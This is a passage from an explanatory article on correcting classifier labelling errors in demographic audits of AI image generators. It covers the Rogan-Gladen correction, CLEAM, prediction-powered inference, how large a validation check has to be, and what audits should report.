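| Logistic regression, all features | 84.29% | 0.145 |
| Support vector machine | 83.80% | 0.205 |
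| Logistic regression, five features | 83.43% | 0.135 |
| Logistic regression, four features | 83.43% | 0.145 |
| Small neural network | 83.35% | 0.103 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.68% | 0.120 |

The least accurate guesser came closest, which shows that small differences in accuracy are a poor basis for choosing between guessers. It doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant, because there were only seven guessers and their accuracies differed by less than two points.

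Their last result applies under certain conditions, including equally large groups and errors unrelated to how the program treats a person. Label errors then always make the difference look smaller than it is, and for a given number of errors, the estimate is most accurate if all of them fall on one group. A real difference of ten points appears as 8.0 with 10% errors in both groups, and as 8.3 with 20% errors in one group and none in the other. Auditors of images shouldn't try to concentrate errors in one group without first checking what they are measuring.

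If a set of generated images shows equal numbers of men and women, mislabelling 10% of each group leaves the measured share of women at exactly 50%, while mislabelling 20% of the women and none of the men lowers it to 40%. A labeller that works well for studying how men and women are portrayed may therefore be a bad one for counting them.

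## Checking and correcting the labels

An auditor who knows how often a labeller is right about women and about men can work back from the reported share of women to the real one. Solving the error formula for the real share p gives:

p = (observed share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

The corrected share of women is (reported share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1), where a is the share of women labelled correctly and b is the share of men labelled correctly. Subtracting 1 − b adjusts for men labelled as women, and dividing by a + b − 1 restores differences to their real size. With FairFace's accuracies of 88.3% for women and 98.7% for men, a reported 44.8% women becomes (0.448 − 0.013) / 0.87, or 50%.

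The correction comes from medicine, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In an earlier study, the test had given the correct result for 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected share is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people to estimate the false-positive rate. An image audit has the same problem when it reports the share of a rare group but has checked the labels on few images of people outside that group.

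### CLEAM

Teo and colleagues built the correction into a method for image generators called CLEAM, short for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Measure a and b on photographs whose labels are known.
2. Run the classifier on s batches of generated images (30 batches of 400 in the main tests) and record the share of women in each batch.
3. Calculate the mean m and the standard deviation σ of those shares.
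4. Put m into the correction formula to get the corrected share.
5. Put both ends of the ordinary 95% interval into the same formula to get a corrected interval.

corrected interval = (m ± 1.96 σ/√s − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

For ResNet-18 on the StyleGAN2 faces, the corrected share is (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930, or 63.8%, close to the 64.2% in the human labels. The table shows all four classifiers on the same faces.

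| Classifier | Reported share of women | Corrected share | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.0% | 63.8% | 62.9–64.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 63.2–64.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 59.6% | 63.4% | 62.8–63.8% |
| VGG-16 | 53.2% | 63.6% | 62.8–64.4% |

The correction reduced the gap between the classifiers from almost eight points to less than half a point. The VGG-16 row may look slightly better than it should, since putting its published accuracies into the formula gives 62.6%, but that is still far better than 53.2%. Across both face generators and both attributes (gender and black hair), the average relative error fell from 8–10% to 0.4–1.2%. For sets of celebrity photographs with known shares, it fell from 17.6% to 0.7% for "young" and from 12.7% to 0.9% for "attractive".

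CLEAM's correction can make an estimate slightly worse when the classifier's errors already cancel. On a set that was exactly half black-haired, ResNet-18 was about equally accurate for both groups and gave an estimate of 50.0%, which CLEAM changed to 50.4%.

CLEAM's intervals are too narrow. For the two face generators, 11 of the 16 corrected intervals contain the human-labelled share, when about 15 should. That is still much better than the uncorrected intervals, none of which contain it. CLEAM treats a and b as exactly known, so its intervals leave out any error in measuring them.

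Teo and colleagues also compared CLEAM with other methods. One, Diversity, estimates balance from how similar the images are to one another. Its error for gender in the StyleGAN2 faces was 14.3%, little better than the 17.1% of VGG-16, the network it uses. Another, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), had errors of 2.0% to 4.3% with ResNet-18, compared with 0.3% to 1.4% for CLEAM. A third method, which retrains the classifier, did no better than making no correction.

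The BBSE result is puzzling, because BBSE also inverts the classifier's confusion matrix and should give nearly the same answer as CLEAM. Teo and colleagues say they put BBSE's weights into CLEAM in place of the accuracies, which may have caused the gap. I wouldn't take the comparison as evidence that one formula is better than the other.

### Do the accuracies carry over?

CLEAM measures a classifier's accuracy on photographs and assumes it is the same on generated images. Teo and colleagues tested this assumption on generated images that people had labelled. On the StyleGAN2 faces, ResNet-18 was 94.0% accurate for women and 98.4% for men, within a point of its accuracy on photographs. For gender on these faces, the largest difference from accuracy on photographs was 1.4 points, for VGG-16. On Stable Diffusion images, CLIP was 99% or 100% accurate for women and 97% or 98% for men across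 five prompts with nearly the same meaning.

These were favourable conditions. Both face generators were trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the classifiers' accuracy was measured on similar portraits. The five prompts all asked for a photo of a face, and none included harder cases such as a welder in a mask or an unhappy woman.

Small changes in accuracy matter most for rare groups. ResNet-18 was 98.3% accurate for men in photographs but 96.6% for men in images from StyleSwin, the other face generator. If 3% of a generator's images showed women and ResNet-18's accuracy for men fell by the same amount, the audit would report 6.1% women, and the correction would lower this only to 4.8%.

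The correction is useless when the classifier's accuracy differs greatly between the images used to measure it and the images being audited. Suppose an auditor measured DeepFace's accuracy on the "happy" faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and then audited a set of "unhappy" ones, half of them women. DeepFace would report 6% women, and the correction would raise that only to 8%.

Correction can make comparisons between generators worse. For balanced sets from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5, DeepFace would report about 26% and 38% women. An auditor who corrected both figures with DeepFace's average accuracy for women, 63.8%, would get 40% and 60%. The false gap would grow from about 12 points to 20, because the formula divides every difference by a + b − 1, including differences that the labeller created.

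*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from real data in which correcting the labels made the error larger. The labeller was a language model that marked other models' exam answers right or wrong, which involves the same arithmetic as labelling images. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge accuracies for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The correction failed because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers.

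Fiedler recommends measuring a + b − 1 separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. But similar values don't guarantee a good correction. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, the judge's two values didn't differ significantly, yet the shared correction produced a false gap of 8.9 points.

An auditor can avoid the problem by correcting each set of images with label accuracies measured on that set. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) includes a similar method that measures error rates separately in each group it compares. An audit of 20 occupations and four generators would need 80 separate checks, so the auditor would probably have to pool prompts that produce similar pictures.

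### Weak labellers

Dividing by a + b − 1 also magnifies chance variation. If an auditor generates 1,000 images, half of them of women, the margin of error with perfect labels is 3.1 percentage points. The next table shows the margin after correction, both when a and b are known exactly and when the auditor has estimated them from 100 women and 100 men. The DeepFace margins are based on the assumption that every man is labelled correctly, which is nearly true.

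| Labeller and images | Women correct | Men correct | a + b − 1 | Margin, accuracies known | Margin, accuracies estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, StyleGAN2 faces | 94.7% | 98.3% | 0.93 | ±3.3 | ±4.3 |
| FairFace, open prompts | 88.3% | 98.7% | 0.87 | ±3.5 | ±5.2 |
| VGG-16, StyleGAN2 faces | 80.1% | 91.9% | 0.72 | ±4.3 | ±7.8 |
| DeepFace, neutral faces | 51.1% | 100% | 0.51 | ±5.3 | ±10.9 |
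| DeepFace, "unhappy" faces | 11.3% | 100% | 0.11 | ±12.7 | ±30.2 |

The last column uses the formula that Edwards and colleagues give for the variance of the corrected share:

[q(1 − q)/n + p²a(1 − a)/w + (1 − p)²b(1 − b)/k] / (a + b − 1)²

Here q is the observed share, n is the number of images in the audit, and w and k are the numbers of women and men in the check. If a + b equals 1, the labeller applies the label "woman" to women and men at the same rate. The formula then divides by zero, and the observed share contains no information about the real share.

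The correction can also give impossible values. Gupta and Brown found no women among 100 programmers generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. FairFace would mislabel about one in 100 men as a woman, so the corrected share of women would be −1.5%. A value slightly below zero can be due to chance, and the auditor can report it as zero. A value well below zero means that the accuracies used in the correction don't fit the images, as with the 102% White share that FairFace's recall implied for disgusted faces.

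According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval that Rogan and Gladen first proposed performs poorly because it assumes a normal distribution. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a later version that adds one right and one wrong answer to each group in the check before calculating the accuracies. In 10,000 simulated evaluations, this later interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did.

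The bootstrap also works if it resamples the checked images as well as the audited ones. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on software that designs drugs, recommends resampling the generated set, the comparison set and the checked subset together. It notes that the interval can be too wide to be informative if the classifier is weak.

### Several groups

To correct the race shares, the auditor needs the whole confusion matrix and solves one equation per group. In the invented example with four race groups, this corrects the reported 62.8% White and 11.3% Latino to the real 60% and 15%.

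The correction works perfectly because the matrix is exactly right. In its Latino row, the labeller called 56% of Latino faces "Latino" and 36% "White". If the auditor had checked 100 Latino faces and found 46% for each label, which is within the margin of error, the corrected shares would be 56.7% White and 18.6% Latino. That Latino share would be 3.6 points too high, about as far off as the uncorrected share, which was 3.7 points too low.

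If the labeller gives two groups nearly the same mix of labels, as FairFace sometimes does with Latino and Middle Eastern faces, their columns of error rates are almost identical and the equations can barely separate the groups' shares. This is the equivalent of a + b being close to 1. Teo and colleagues give the equations for three groups but didn't test them because they lacked a large labelled dataset. Merging the confused groups makes the correction stable again, but it then gives only their combined share.

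### Hand-labelling a random subset

Another approach doesn't need separate accuracies for each group. The auditor labels a random subset of the audit's own images by hand, measures how far off the software's share is in that subset, and adjusts the total by the same amount:

estimate = software's share in all images + (human share − software's share in the subset)

Survey statisticians have long used this idea. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it to many other statistics and proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the software is.

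Suppose software labels 24% of 10,000 generated people as women (invented numbers). An auditor picks 400 of the images at random and has people label them.

| Human label | Software says "woman" | Software says "man" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Man | 4 | 276 | 280 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

In the subset, people found 30% women and the software found 25%, so the estimate is 24% + 5%, or 29%. The margin of error is:

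1.96 × √(v_d/n + v_f/N)

v_d is the variance of the difference between the software's label and the human label in the n checked images, and v_f is the variance of the software's labels in all N images. This gives a margin of error of ±2.7 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 30% ± 4.5 points, so adding the software's labels reduces the margin as much as about 700 extra human labels would. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 28.7% from the same numbers.

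The subset has to be random. If the auditor had chosen 200 women and 200 men, the software would have found 40.7% women in the subset, and the estimate would be 24% + 9.3%, or 33.3%. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 28.7%, because it uses only the accuracy within each group. For this reason, Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the formula when the check and the audit contain different mixes of groups. The formula still needs the right accuracies, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient set of examples can misstate the correction if the hard cases are concentrated elsewhere.

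In *Do NOT Classify and Count* (EACL 2026), Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues combine human and automatic labels differently. They use 100 human labels to set plausible ranges for the real share and for the automatic labeller's hit rate and false-alarm rate. They then narrow those ranges to combinations that fit the labeller's count on the remaining images. The result is a distribution for the real share that includes the uncertainty about the labeller's error rates.

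Saaro and colleagues tested this on text and on pictures from three image generators, which were asked to draw a given number of animals. For each generator, people labelled 100 pictures and three programs labelled 10,000. The programs' accuracy varied by generator. When people said the number of animals was wrong, the detector YOLOv8 agreed on 29 of 39 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on 32 of 35 from FLUX.1-dev. The researchers conclude that a labeller needs to be checked separately for each generator.

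They also calculated how much information the automatic labels added. In the best case, 9,900 of them added as much as 270 human labels. In the worst case, the resulting estimate was less precise than one based on the 100 human labels alone. Good labellers do better at judging gender than at counting animals, but the result shows that an audit with 10,000 automatic labels can contain much less information than its size suggests.

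Sometimes an auditor gets a more precise estimate by ignoring the software and using only hand labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected share is more precise than one estimated from the same number of hand-labelled images alone, assuming that automatic labels are free and unlimited. If the software is equally accurate for both groups, it must be at least 85% accurate for the correction to help, even in a balanced set. At 95% accuracy, the correction helps only if the smaller group makes up more than about 6% of the images. For a group as rare as Latino physicians in Lee, Morcos and colleagues' audit, at about 1%, an auditor would do better to hand-label a random sample. Fiedler describes a refinement, PPI++, that gives the software's labels less weight the less useful they are, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between the two methods.

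### How large a check must be

In the audit that Gupta and Brown published in September 2026, DeepFace's labels matched one reviewer's on 48 of 50 images (96%). With only 50 images, the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 99%, so DeepFace's error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

Even so, the check is large enough to support the main result. If the images had shown equal numbers of men and women, DeepFace could have labelled 76.4% of the people as men only if it labelled at most 47% of the women correctly, or fewer if it also mislabelled any men. With that many errors, the chance of finding two or fewer in 50 would be about 1 in 26,000. Even with an error rate of 13%, men would be at least 63% of the people in the images.

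The check is too small to confirm most of the other results, including the comparison between versions that the audit's title, *Newer Is Not Fairer*, refers to. DeepFace labelled 77.3% of the people from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as men and 70.1% of those from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Both versions could have drawn the same 31.5% women if DeepFace recognised 95% of the women from the newer version and 72% of those from the older one. The 50 checked images would have included about 12 from version 2.1, and with those accuracies, about one of the 12 would have had the wrong label. Two errors in 50 are therefore as consistent with that explanation as with a real improvement. The drop from SDXL, at 81.0% men, is larger and harder to attribute to labelling errors, but the check can't rule that out either.

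Image size may also have affected the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-image-1, which drew 68.5% men for five occupations, and the Stable Diffusion versions, which drew 84.5%. Gupta and Brown note that GPT-image-1's pictures were twice as wide and twice as high, which could have changed DeepFace's accuracy.

They also report that DeepFace labelled 59.1% of the people White, 9.7% Black, 6.0% Latino and 0.7% Indian. They checked only the gender labels by hand, although DeepFace makes more mistakes on race.

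The size of a check should depend on the smaller group. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within five points takes about 140 images of that group. If a quarter of the people are women, a random sample would need about 550 images to include that many. An auditor can save work by choosing a different mix. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the narrowest interval comes from checking roughly this ratio of men to women:

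men checked / women checked = (1/q − 1) × √((1 − b)/(1 − a))

With FairFace's error rates and an observed share q of 20% women, 200 checks should cover about 114 men and 86 women. A random sample of the same size would include only about 40 women. The auditor doesn't know in advance which images show women, but can check more of those the software labelled "woman" and then weight the results back to the audit's real mix. Naming the gender in the prompt would also produce enough images of women, but their faces may be easier to label than those in the audit.

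### What an audit should report

Fiedler's checklist for evaluations marked by language models needs few changes for image audits. A reader could judge a published percentage if the audit gave the following:

- The labeller's name, version and settings, the labels it could choose from, and the number of images it left unlabelled. For DeepFace, the settings should include whether it had to find a face.
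- The full confusion matrix from a check on the audit's own images, as counts. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön published FairFace's accuracy and the share of labels they discarded, which is more than most audits do. But a single accuracy for race isn't enough to correct the share of any one group.
- Who did the checking, how they chose the images, and how often two people agreed.
- The observed share and the corrected one side by side, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the accuracies.
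- For any comparison between prompts or generators, the labeller's accuracy on each. If the accuracies differ, or the check is too small to tell, the audit should make a weaker claim.
- The target and the reason for choosing it. Smith and colleagues found that audits often define fairness as equal shares without justifying that choice.

Labels are also easier to check when other people can see the pictures. Gupta and Brown published their code and settings but kept the images private to prevent misuse. Because they used fixed random seeds, another team could generate much the same 8,000 pictures and label a few hundred by hand. The 100 pictures from GPT-image-1 can't be regenerated this way because the model runs only on OpenAI's servers.
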